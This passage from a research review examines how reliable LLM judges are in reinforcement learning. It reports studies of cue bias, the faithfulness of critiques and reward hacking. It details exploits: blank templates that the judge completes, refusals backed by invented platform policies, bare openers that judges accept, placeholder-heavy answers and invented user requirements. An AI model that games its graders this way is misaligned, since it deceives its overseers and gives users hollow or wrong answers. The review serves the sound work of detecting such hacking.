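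Tapwal and colleagues proposed a standard that doesn't depend on recognising a mention. Let *r* be the judge's verdict, *e* its explanation, *X* the texts it compares and *C* the cue. A judge is *cue-invariant* if

P(*r* | *X*, *C*) = P(*r* | *X*)

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*]

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises detail. The first equation requires each verdict to be equally likely whatever the label. The second requires the explanations to stay the same on average.

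The paper treats invariance as necessary for reliable explanations, but the second equation is too strict to be a necessary condition. A judge that noted the labels and wrote that it would disregard them would violate it while behaving well. A judge that was swayed by the labels and openly said so would also violate it. A violation shows that the cue affected the explanation, but someone still has to read the explanation to find out how.

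To test for invariance, the researchers ran five small judges under five conditions. The *blind* condition had no labels. The *truth* condition labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older summarising algorithm's, and *flip* reversed those labels. *Placebo* used credible badges that carried no information. In *reveal-after*, the judge saw the reversed labels and gave a verdict, then saw the correct labels and was asked again. In most of the tests, both summaries actually came from the same language model, so that their quality would differ little. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge preferred summary 1 when asked for a verdict and a brief explanation.

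| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

These judges are not cue-invariant. But if they had been following the labels' content, reversing the labels should have pushed the counts for summary 1 below those in the blind condition, and every judge still favoured summary 1. They seem to have reacted to the presence of labels, or to something else that set summary 1 apart. When the correct labels were revealed, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Even Mistral, which had chosen summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, changed 76%. The request to reconsider may account for many of these changes, but no condition tested this by asking judges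 to reconsider without new labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations from the blind and labelled conditions when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpreted as substantial rewriting. Under their formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2, a distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5. Two English explanations of the same comparison would normally have a positive similarity, so the published distances probably weren't calculated with the published formula. They support the claim that the wording changed, but they don't show how much it changed.

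Two other cues, padding and a more assertive tone with the same facts, were part of the summaries themselves and so were closer to what a policy could learn. Under the plain prompt, each moved between 4% and 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary. In the tone test, however, 48% to 67% of the explanations used language that matched the tone, such as praise for precision. Many explanations therefore reflected the tone even when it had not changed the verdict.

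### Noticing a cue and using it

Citations are another cue that a policy could learn to produce. In the ibuprofen example, it might end its answer with the name of a prescribing guideline, whether or not the guideline supported the advice. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested how three recent judges respond to added citations. They took answers that already contained their evidence and added a block of source names and citation marks that repeated it. The two versions had the same substance, so the right verdict was a tie. On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

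When the cited version won, every critique contained words about sources or citations, and many described that version as better supported or easier to verify. Someone reading the critiques would easily suspect that citations had influenced the judges. The result probably differs from the one for dates because a citation sounds like a good reason to prefer an answer.

The critiques of ties complicate this.

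| Judge | Critiques with citation words when the cited version won | When the judge declared a tie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 100% | 15.6% |

Zhao and colleagues distinguish noticing a cue from using it. A judge can write about the citations and still decide that they don't matter, so a mention is more informative for some judges than for others. DeepSeek picked the cited version in 47% of comparisons. If these rates apply to those comparisons, the chance that it picked the cited version rises to 85% when its critique mentions citations. For GPT-5.5, a mention leaves the chance at about 86%.

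The rates may overstate the problem, because Zhao and colleagues don't break them down by prompt. Some prompts told judges to ignore citations, and judges that obeyed might well have said so in their critiques. Still, the label-swap study found something similar with ethnicity. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 25% of its critiques with no net shift in its verdicts, and Qwen3 did so in 46% with a shift of 3 points.

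Even an accurate mention can be too vague to identify the exploit. Zhao and colleagues separated the citation block into parts and gave GPT-5.5 each part alone. The full block won 74.5% of comparisons, and source names without the full evidence won 58.8%. Evidence text without source names never won and lost to the plain answer 83.8% of the time. The preference therefore came from the source names, but a critique calling the answer "better supported" would lead an auditor to examine the evidence.

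### Making the judge fix its evidence first

If a cue influences the verdict and the explanation follows the verdict, one remedy is to have the judge commit to its evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal and colleagues' notes-first prompt, described earlier, does this by having the judge score the summaries from its notes alone. With this prompt, labels changed almost no verdicts, padding and assertive tone changed at most 2%, and judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal.

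Most of that stability came from ties. The judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels, and about as often with them. On these summaries the ties were usually right, since two human annotators independently marked 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs as ties. But a judge that almost always declares a tie is hard to sway and gives a policy almost nothing to learn from. The label tests used summaries of nearly equal quality, so they can't show whether judges using the procedure would still pick the better summary when quality differs.

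Zhao and colleagues tested for this loss with 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations had a missing or weakened step in its support. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Under a plain prompt, the three judges chose the complete answer at least 99.5% of the time. Under a prompt to put correctness first and give no credit for citations or polish, Claude's rate fell to 71.5% and DeepSeek's to 79%, with ties making up the rest. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99%. The second prompt allowed the judges to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, so Claude and DeepSeek should have counted the difference when they declared ties.

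A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. In the first call, the judge rewrote both answers into a fixed form with fields for the conclusion, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. The form left out source names and citation marks. In the second call, the judge compared the two forms without seeing the original answers. Judges using this procedure chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time and declared a tie on every pair that differed only in citations. The procedure cost five to six times as much as a single call, which is a serious expense in a training run with a million graded answers.

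Citations cannot directly affect the second call's verdict because they are not in its input. They are in the first call's input, and could affect what it records in the form's field for missing support. Because the form includes that field, the first call may decide much of the comparison before the second begins. An auditor can check whether citations had this effect by comparing the completed forms with the original answers. A one-sentence reason written after the verdict gives the auditor less to check.

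## Critiques checked against human reasons and stronger judges

Without a planted cue, an auditor doesn't know in advance what a critique should mention, so they need something else to compare it with. Some researchers have compared critiques with the reasons people gave for preferring one answer. Others had stronger judges regrade the same answers, then studied the critiques where the grades differed.

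### Matching a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a measure called *rationale consistency*, the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two answers and explained their choices. GPT-5 split the explanations into single points and dropped vague ones, leaving three to seven points per comparison. Each judge then listed five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how fully each of the judge's reasons covered each human point. A reason could count towards only one point, so a broad remark such as "follows the instructions better" could not cover three. The score is a form of recall:

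rationale consistency = average of (*S* / *H*)

Here *H* is the number of human points in a comparison and *S* is the highest total that one-to-one matching can reach.

In one example, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred answer B. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B, but their reasons differed.

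| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |
| **Score** | **0 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clear labels and the heading "Under 100 Characters". The first slogan in A has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without, so o3's complaint about the limit is correct if hashtags count. o3-mini's remark about B's heading is also correct, but a judge that rewards such a heading is easy to exploit, because a policy could learn to claim that it kept to a limit without doing so.

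The best rationale consistency score among 19 models was only about 0.4. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching. On 207 creative-writing comparisons labelled by other annotators, the models ranked in much the same order (correlation 0.85). Most of these models date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

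A score of 0.4 may also sound worse than it is. Human annotators don't always give the same reasons as each other, and it is hard to say what a good score would be without knowing how often they do. GPT-5 was also told to keep only points about faults, so a judge that justified its choice by the winner's strengths would match few of them, even if its reasons were sound.

Wang and colleagues, whose French Revolution example appeared earlier, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. They also used HelpSteer3, and counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments didn't sufficiently match the human annotator's. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Incorrect verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

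The same team checked its method on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. The results matter to auditors who plan to have a model check critiques.

| Model checking the critiques | Correct when comparing main points with the human critique | Correct without the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 of 49 | 36 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 49 | 13 of 49 |

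A training log contains no human critiques, so an auditor would usually have to do the task without them, which is harder. The sample is small, but the differences are large, and two of the three models did no better than chance without the human critique.

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that models whose scores agree with people's also give similar reasons. Hua, Jiao and Song had seven models score 30 emails that American students had written in Chinese. They then measured how similar in meaning each model's explanation was to one human rater's, on a scale where 1 means identical. When a model gave the same score as the rater, the average similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, depending on the model.

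The paper's own results don't support this claim well. For six of the seven models, the model's and the rater's explanations were more similar on average when their scores differed by one point than when they matched, although one of those averages rests on a single email. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but OpenAI's o1, whose scores agreed much less, gave explanations more similar to the rater's. The measure is also a poor test of whether two explanations give the same reasons. Before comparing the texts, the researchers deleted common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "addresses the question" and "does not address the question" would have looked almost the same.

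### What training does to a judge's reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also tested the usual practice of rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The researchers also trained a version with a combined reward:

reward = (score for the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

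The score depends on how many of the judge's reasons match the human ones and where the matches appear in its list. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge matches three. If those are the first three on its list, it scores 0.75. If they come third, fourth and fifth, after two that match nothing, it scores 0.36. With this score as the reward, rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, it reached only 25.3%, barely above its starting point.

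The two versions earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the difference in their critiques. DeepSeek-R1 labelled common flaws in each reason, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under verdict-only training but fell to 0.05% under the combined reward. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in word choice. Their judge trained only on verdicts used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" more often, while a judge also rewarded for its critiques used more words like "incorrect" and "unrelated".

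This is another reason for an auditor to be wary of "thorough" in the ibuprofen example, since a judge trained only on verdicts may use such words about almost anything. The auditor can partly allow for this by checking whether the word becomes more common during the run. If the developer kept the judge fixed, any increase must come from changes in the policy's answers.

### Why a match with human reasons doesn't reveal the cause

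Rationale consistency, like Sun and colleagues' three measures, shows only whether a judge's stated reasons are plausible. A judge could list all four human reasons in the advertising example and still have chosen B for its emoji.

The score can also be low when a critique is faithful. If the heading and emoji did decide o3-mini's verdict, its critique was faithful and would help an auditor more than one that gave expert reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes o3-mini as a case of "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, but a score of zero out of four is not evidence of pretence. Only a feature test on the emoji and the heading could have shown what decided the verdict.

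The prompt for the trained judges adds to the problem by asking them to predict which answer human experts would favour, so the reasons they give are partly a guess at what experts would write. Rewarding reasons that match the annotators' strengthens the incentive to guess. A judge that was swayed by emoji and said so would get no reward for that reason, since no annotator listed emoji, and putting it first would lower the judge's score. The judge could score higher by writing that B kept to the limit, even if the emoji still decided the verdict.

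Some evidence suggests that the combined reward improved the judge's verdicts as well as its wording. The larger of the two judges scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, against 75.7% for its verdict-only counterpart. A policy trained with the combined-reward judge also scored higher on a creative-writing benchmark, 69.1% against 62.0%. If the judge had only learned to attach better reasons to the same verdicts, neither score should have changed much. At least some of the checking in its critiques probably affected its verdicts, though these results don't show which critiques were faithful.

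Judges can also hack a reward for good critiques. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for the share of humans' points it covered, it learned to write too many criticisms. They switched to a measure that also penalised criticisms that matched no human point, but in long runs the judge began repeating the same ones. Its critique reward rose while its verdicts got worse.

### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

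Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with stronger judges instead of with people. In their medical and science runs, each prompt had its own rubric, and the judge marked every criterion as met or not met. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they regraded each policy's answers to 300 test prompts with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

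They wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Their *exploitation rate* covers only criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 updates earlier:

exploitation rate = Σ *w*·*N*·*J* / Σ *w*·*N*

Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 if not, and *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit and 0 if any accepts it. Suppose the late ibuprofen answer has gained credit for three criteria since the previous check.

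| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 2 | All three accept |
| Suggests rest and fluids and says how long to try them | 3 | Two reject, one accepts |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor before combining the drugs | 5 | All three reject |

The exploitation rate is 5 / (2 + 3 + 5), or 50%. The second criterion doesn't count as exploited because the measure cautiously requires a unanimous rejection. The missing warning about lisinopril doesn't affect the rate either, because the rate tracks the credits a policy gains, not those it loses.

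| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the newly earned credit by weight. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose about 25 percentage points.

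The increase is better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level, since a weak judge makes mistakes even before training. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, as judged by the panel's majority vote. A rising rate could also mean that real improvements had run out while mistakes continued at the same pace. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the answers did get worse. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest score after 200 updates and had lost about a fifth of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

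The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. The researchers compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 criterion judgments in each field, using a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. In medicine, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Unanimous panel verdicts scored 80.5, no better than a single member. So when the panel rejects a credit from the strong judge, experts might agree with either. Some of the remaining 15% to 28% may be ordinary disagreement about what a criterion requires.

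Regular panel checks are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the difference between the answers' average log-probabilities per token with and without the rubric. It narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped improving when the panel's scores did. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it does not identify an exploit.

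### Explaining the wrong credits

Critiques helped to explain the wrong credits that the panel had identified. In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation for the credit and the panel's three explanations for refusing it. It then wrote one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types of failure, and a smaller model sorted the cases.

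| Failure | Share | Example from the ibuprofen answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | It credits "suggests rest and says how long to try it" when the answer only suggests rest |
| The judge credits something that the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | It credits "warns that ibuprofen can affect blood pressure" because the answer says everyone is different |
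| The judge accepts something related but less precise | 29.4% | It credits "says to ask before combining the drugs" for general advice to see a professional |

The weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the shares were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. As training went on, the policies got more credit from the same weaknesses and did not seem to discover new ones.

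This is the best example so far of critiques helping to diagnose reward hacking at scale, and it worked because the researchers already knew which credits to examine. A judge that wrongly credits general advice will typically write something like "The response recommends consulting a healthcare professional." That sentence is true, and the same judge would write it about a criterion that the answer fully met. The panel's objection reveals the problem by pointing out that the answer never connects the advice to the two drugs. Someone reading only the training judge's explanations would have had to check each one against the answer and the exact wording of the criterion, which amounts to regrading the answer.

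The method also assumes the panel is right, so if the panel had misread a criterion, the result would still have been recorded as a failure by the training judge. GPT-5.4, the diagnostician, was itself a member of the panel and was instructed to begin every sentence with "The verifier failed because it".

The categories also don't identify which feature of the answers earned the credit. Under the weak judge, medical answers became 4.1 times as long. Longer answers touch on more topics, which gives a lenient judge more to accept, but length may also have made the judge more lenient towards everything else. Distinguishing these possibilities would take a feature test, because a judge affected by length could still point to a relevant sentence for each credit in its explanations.

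### What judges with the rubric missed

In the medical run with the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed low and steady, so by that measure the run was fairly healthy. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel's models compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

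The judges without the rubric also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something (presence criteria) carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

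The decline comes from the combined effect of all the additions on the answer, which few of the criteria covered, so no critique of a single criterion would have exposed it. A critique such as "The response lists four common causes" is correct under the relevant criterion, and so is a panel that agrees with it. An auditor who read a few outputs would at least have noticed that they had almost tripled in length.

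Even without the rubric, the judging prompt listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The two sets of answers differed in much this way, so the prompt may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. The trained policy's answers contained more incorrect claims, but also more claims altogether. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to have more errors, but the share of their claims that were wrong was no higher.

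Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. The judges' overall rating of the answers fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The smaller drop is consistent with one-sided rubrics causing the decline, though the prompts also differed. They describe their evidence as correlational and suggest testing this next by adding negative criteria or changing the weights. The result also limits what can be concluded from the good HealthBench scores under the strong judge, because the rubric still mostly rewards inclusion.

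### One rule at a time or all at once

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same criterion depending on what else is in the prompt. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges on 500 exchanges between users and AI models. They used 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge assessed every rule in a separate call and then all 57 in a single call.

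A parent asked an AI model whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the model replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 considered only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation, writing that the reply "crosses from general information into regulated medical advice". When it considered all 57 rules, it found no violation and mentioned only "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer". Liao and colleagues show the judge's reasoning in both cases side by side on the project's website. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the medical and science runs, also changed its verdict on a reply urging a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. Under a single rule, it judged that the reply could be encouraging illegal behaviour, but under all 57, it called the advice safe.

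Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and in nearly all of these cases the judge was more lenient when given the full set. Liao and colleagues also report an *inconsistency rate*, the share of exchanges where the verdict on the full set conflicts with the separate verdicts, such as when a judge finds a violation under a single rule but none under the full set. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57.

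Some of that increase would occur even if a long list had no effect on how judges read each rule. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation in 1% of its separate checks. With 57 independent checks, it would raise at least one false alarm in 44% of harmless exchanges (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). It would then appear inconsistent if it correctly cleared the same exchange when given all the rules together. The rule-by-rule comparison is stronger evidence because it doesn't accumulate these errors. Neither measure shows which verdict is right, although Liao and colleagues cite a study of rubrics in which separate checks gave better results.

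When judges had to give a verdict on each rule before their overall verdict, the rule verdicts almost always agreed with the overall one within the same response. An auditor reading the log would therefore find nothing wrong, because the contradiction appears only when somebody asks the judge about a rule again by itself. Making judges go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

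It is uncertain how far this applies to judges that grade with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges assessed about 26 criteria per prompt in one call. When the researchers had judges grade each criterion separately on the medical answers with expert labels, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points, though individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions. The direction of any effect is also unclear. In the 57-rule test, a judge is lenient when it answers "no violation". If long lists simply make judges answer "no" more often, they would make judges stricter with a rubric that gives points for "yes".

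An auditor can use these contradictions to choose which critiques to read, as Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel. Asking the training judge about one criterion at a time takes many more calls but doesn't require a stronger model. This check will miss any mistake that the judge repeats when asked about a single criterion, such as giving credit for a warning about two particular drugs when the response only gives general advice to see a professional.

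## Exploits found by reading high-reward outputs

An auditor who has only the log can still read the policy's answers. In four studies of training runs, an exploit was obvious from the answers alone, in one case after a stronger judge had approved them. Researchers publish the exploits they notice, so we can't tell from these cases how often reading fails. A fifth study, on school arithmetic, shows one way reading can fail.

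### Blanks that the judge filled in

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to propose research ideas. Each prompt was a research question taken from a published paper. The judge received the question, the paper's abstract and the policy's idea, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's main method and 0 otherwise. The final judge consisted of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, two that debated and one that decided, but an earlier version may have been in use when the exploit appeared.

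The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose steeply and levelled off near 1 by the eleventh. The researchers read samples that had earned a reward of 1 and found no ideas in them, only the required tags and filler text where the reasoning and the answer should go.

According to Salimi and colleagues, the judge completed the form itself. It had the abstract in its prompt, so it wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning and then found that the idea matched the abstract. They describe this reasoning but don't print it. If their description is right, the critiques probably read well on their own, because they would have contained specific and accurate accounts of a method, but they would have been obviously wrong to anyone who also read the outputs. This is the most extreme form of the false claim in the earlier table of four cases, and a reader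 with no expertise could have checked it in seconds.

The reward curve was also a warning sign. The questions were meant to be short and reveal nothing about the solution. One example, how to automate and accelerate the generation of research ideas, has many reasonable answers. To match the published method almost every time, a policy would need information that isn't in the question.

The policy may have copied the blank form from its prompt. The prompt printed in the paper shows the required tags with bracketed descriptions of what belongs inside them, and a model that repeated this layout without filling it in would produce something close to the exploit. This is a guess, but it would explain how the policy first came to sample the exploit.

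The researchers fixed the problem by changing the prompt for the judge's debating models, instructing them not to create an idea when the text is only a placeholder. By reading outputs, they had also found milder exploits, including ideas that were far too long, too vague to be wrong, or full of irrelevant detail.

### Invented grounds for refusing

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an exploit that a stronger judge had missed. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge, had it score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some gave only a number, while others also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against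 these smaller judges, and periodically had the gold-standard judge regrade each policy's answers to 1,000 test prompts.

When number-only judges were used for training, their scores climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard scores rose and then fell. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both sets of scores climbed, though the gold-standard scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. An auditor who compared the training judge with a stronger one, as in the panel study of rubric training, would have passed the reasoning-judge runs.

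The researchers read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the request, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of its answer, an assessment that praised the refusal, and the text of an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. In the printed example, the user wanted at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful.

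Liu and colleagues also print the gold-standard judge's reasoning about that answer. The judge wrote that the essay was disallowed and the refusal correct, added "There's no adversarial content", and gave it a 9. The judge had instructions to check for text crafted to win a high score. The researchers then rewrote those instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this strategy, and the judge still missed it.

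This critique would have helped an auditor who read it beside the user's request, because the request is harmless and the ban on essays appears only in the policy's answer. Even without the answers, an auditor might have wondered why so many critiques approved of a refusal. The paper doesn't include the training judge's reasoning, but that judge had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge, so it probably accepted the invented policies in similar words.

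The imitation may partly explain why the stronger judge didn't help. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the resulting policies fooled only the training judge. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have distinguished the two kinds of judge at 4 billion parameters, where their agreement with the gold-standard scores was 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without, out of 100.

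But the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 judged the researchers' runs of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets. It answered the request, then restated the request with strict extra requirements that its answer met. It surrounded both with repeated claims that the text had ended and was correct. In the printed example, the user had asked for a script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. In its critique, GPT-4.1 attributed the invented requirements to the user and marked down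 the rival answer for ignoring them. It also described the policy's answer as concise, with "nothing extra", although the output runs to several pages. A reader could have spotted the invented requirements by comparing the critique with the user's request, without seeing the output.

The benchmark's prompt for technical questions tells GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, which should give it an independent standard. In this case, GPT-4.1 copied the policy's script as its own answer. The script calls a screenshot function that doesn't exist in MoviePy, the video library it uses, so neither copy would run. A reader can spot the repeated endings at a glance, but would have to run the code or know the library to find the broken call.

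### Empty openings and templates

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found a simpler exploit when a training run collapsed. The policy was learning to answer reasoning questions, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the policy drifted far from its starting model. The responses had become stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge consistently accepted them.

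This judge replied only YES or NO, so there are no critiques to read. If it had explained its verdicts, it might have worked out the solution and credited the response with it, as the judge of research ideas did. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the finding that such responses were much less successful when the question was removed from the judge's prompt. A judge that can't see the question is less able to work out the solution.

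The researchers then submitted stock openings and bare punctuation as complete answers to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted ten such inputs 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted them only 9% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. Training a judge on 20,000 extra examples in which the response was only an opening sentence and the right verdict was NO brought the rate close to zero, even for inputs that weren't among the examples.

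The exploit in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made answers longer. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak of about 67%.

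Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little. Every late science answer ran to the maximum length. By update 600, GPT-4o-mini was accepting 89.5% of the science criteria, but Claude rejected almost half of the ones it accepted. Claude passed criteria that asked for a comparison 42% of the time, compared with 60% for those that asked for an example.

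Yang and colleagues publish neither the answers nor the judges' explanations. GPT-4o-mini's explanations probably pointed to something that was actually in the answer, such as a heading about limitations, based on the cases where it wrongly gave credit as the weak judge in the panel study. An auditor would have to look under the heading to see that the section was empty.

The rubrics may be partly responsible for templated answers. One printed medical rubric, for a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury, requires a section with a particular title, an exact phrase, and two synonyms that each appear at least twice. A policy trained on criteria like these will learn templates even if the judge makes no mistakes, so an auditor who finds templated answers should read the rubric before attributing them to judge errors.

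The paper is named after its remedy, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each update so that no template is rewarded every time. When the researchers dropped about half of the criteria, the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policies late in training were 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science. This suggests that the policies had overfitted to a fixed set of criteria, though almost every setting had only one training run.

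### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Unlike the exploits above, those described in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) can't be spotted without checking a fact. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was to solve school math word problems from GSM8K. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as its one-word reply, so the judge wrote no critiques.

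The table shows four of the twelve pairings of judge and policy, from the start of training to about update 150.

| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
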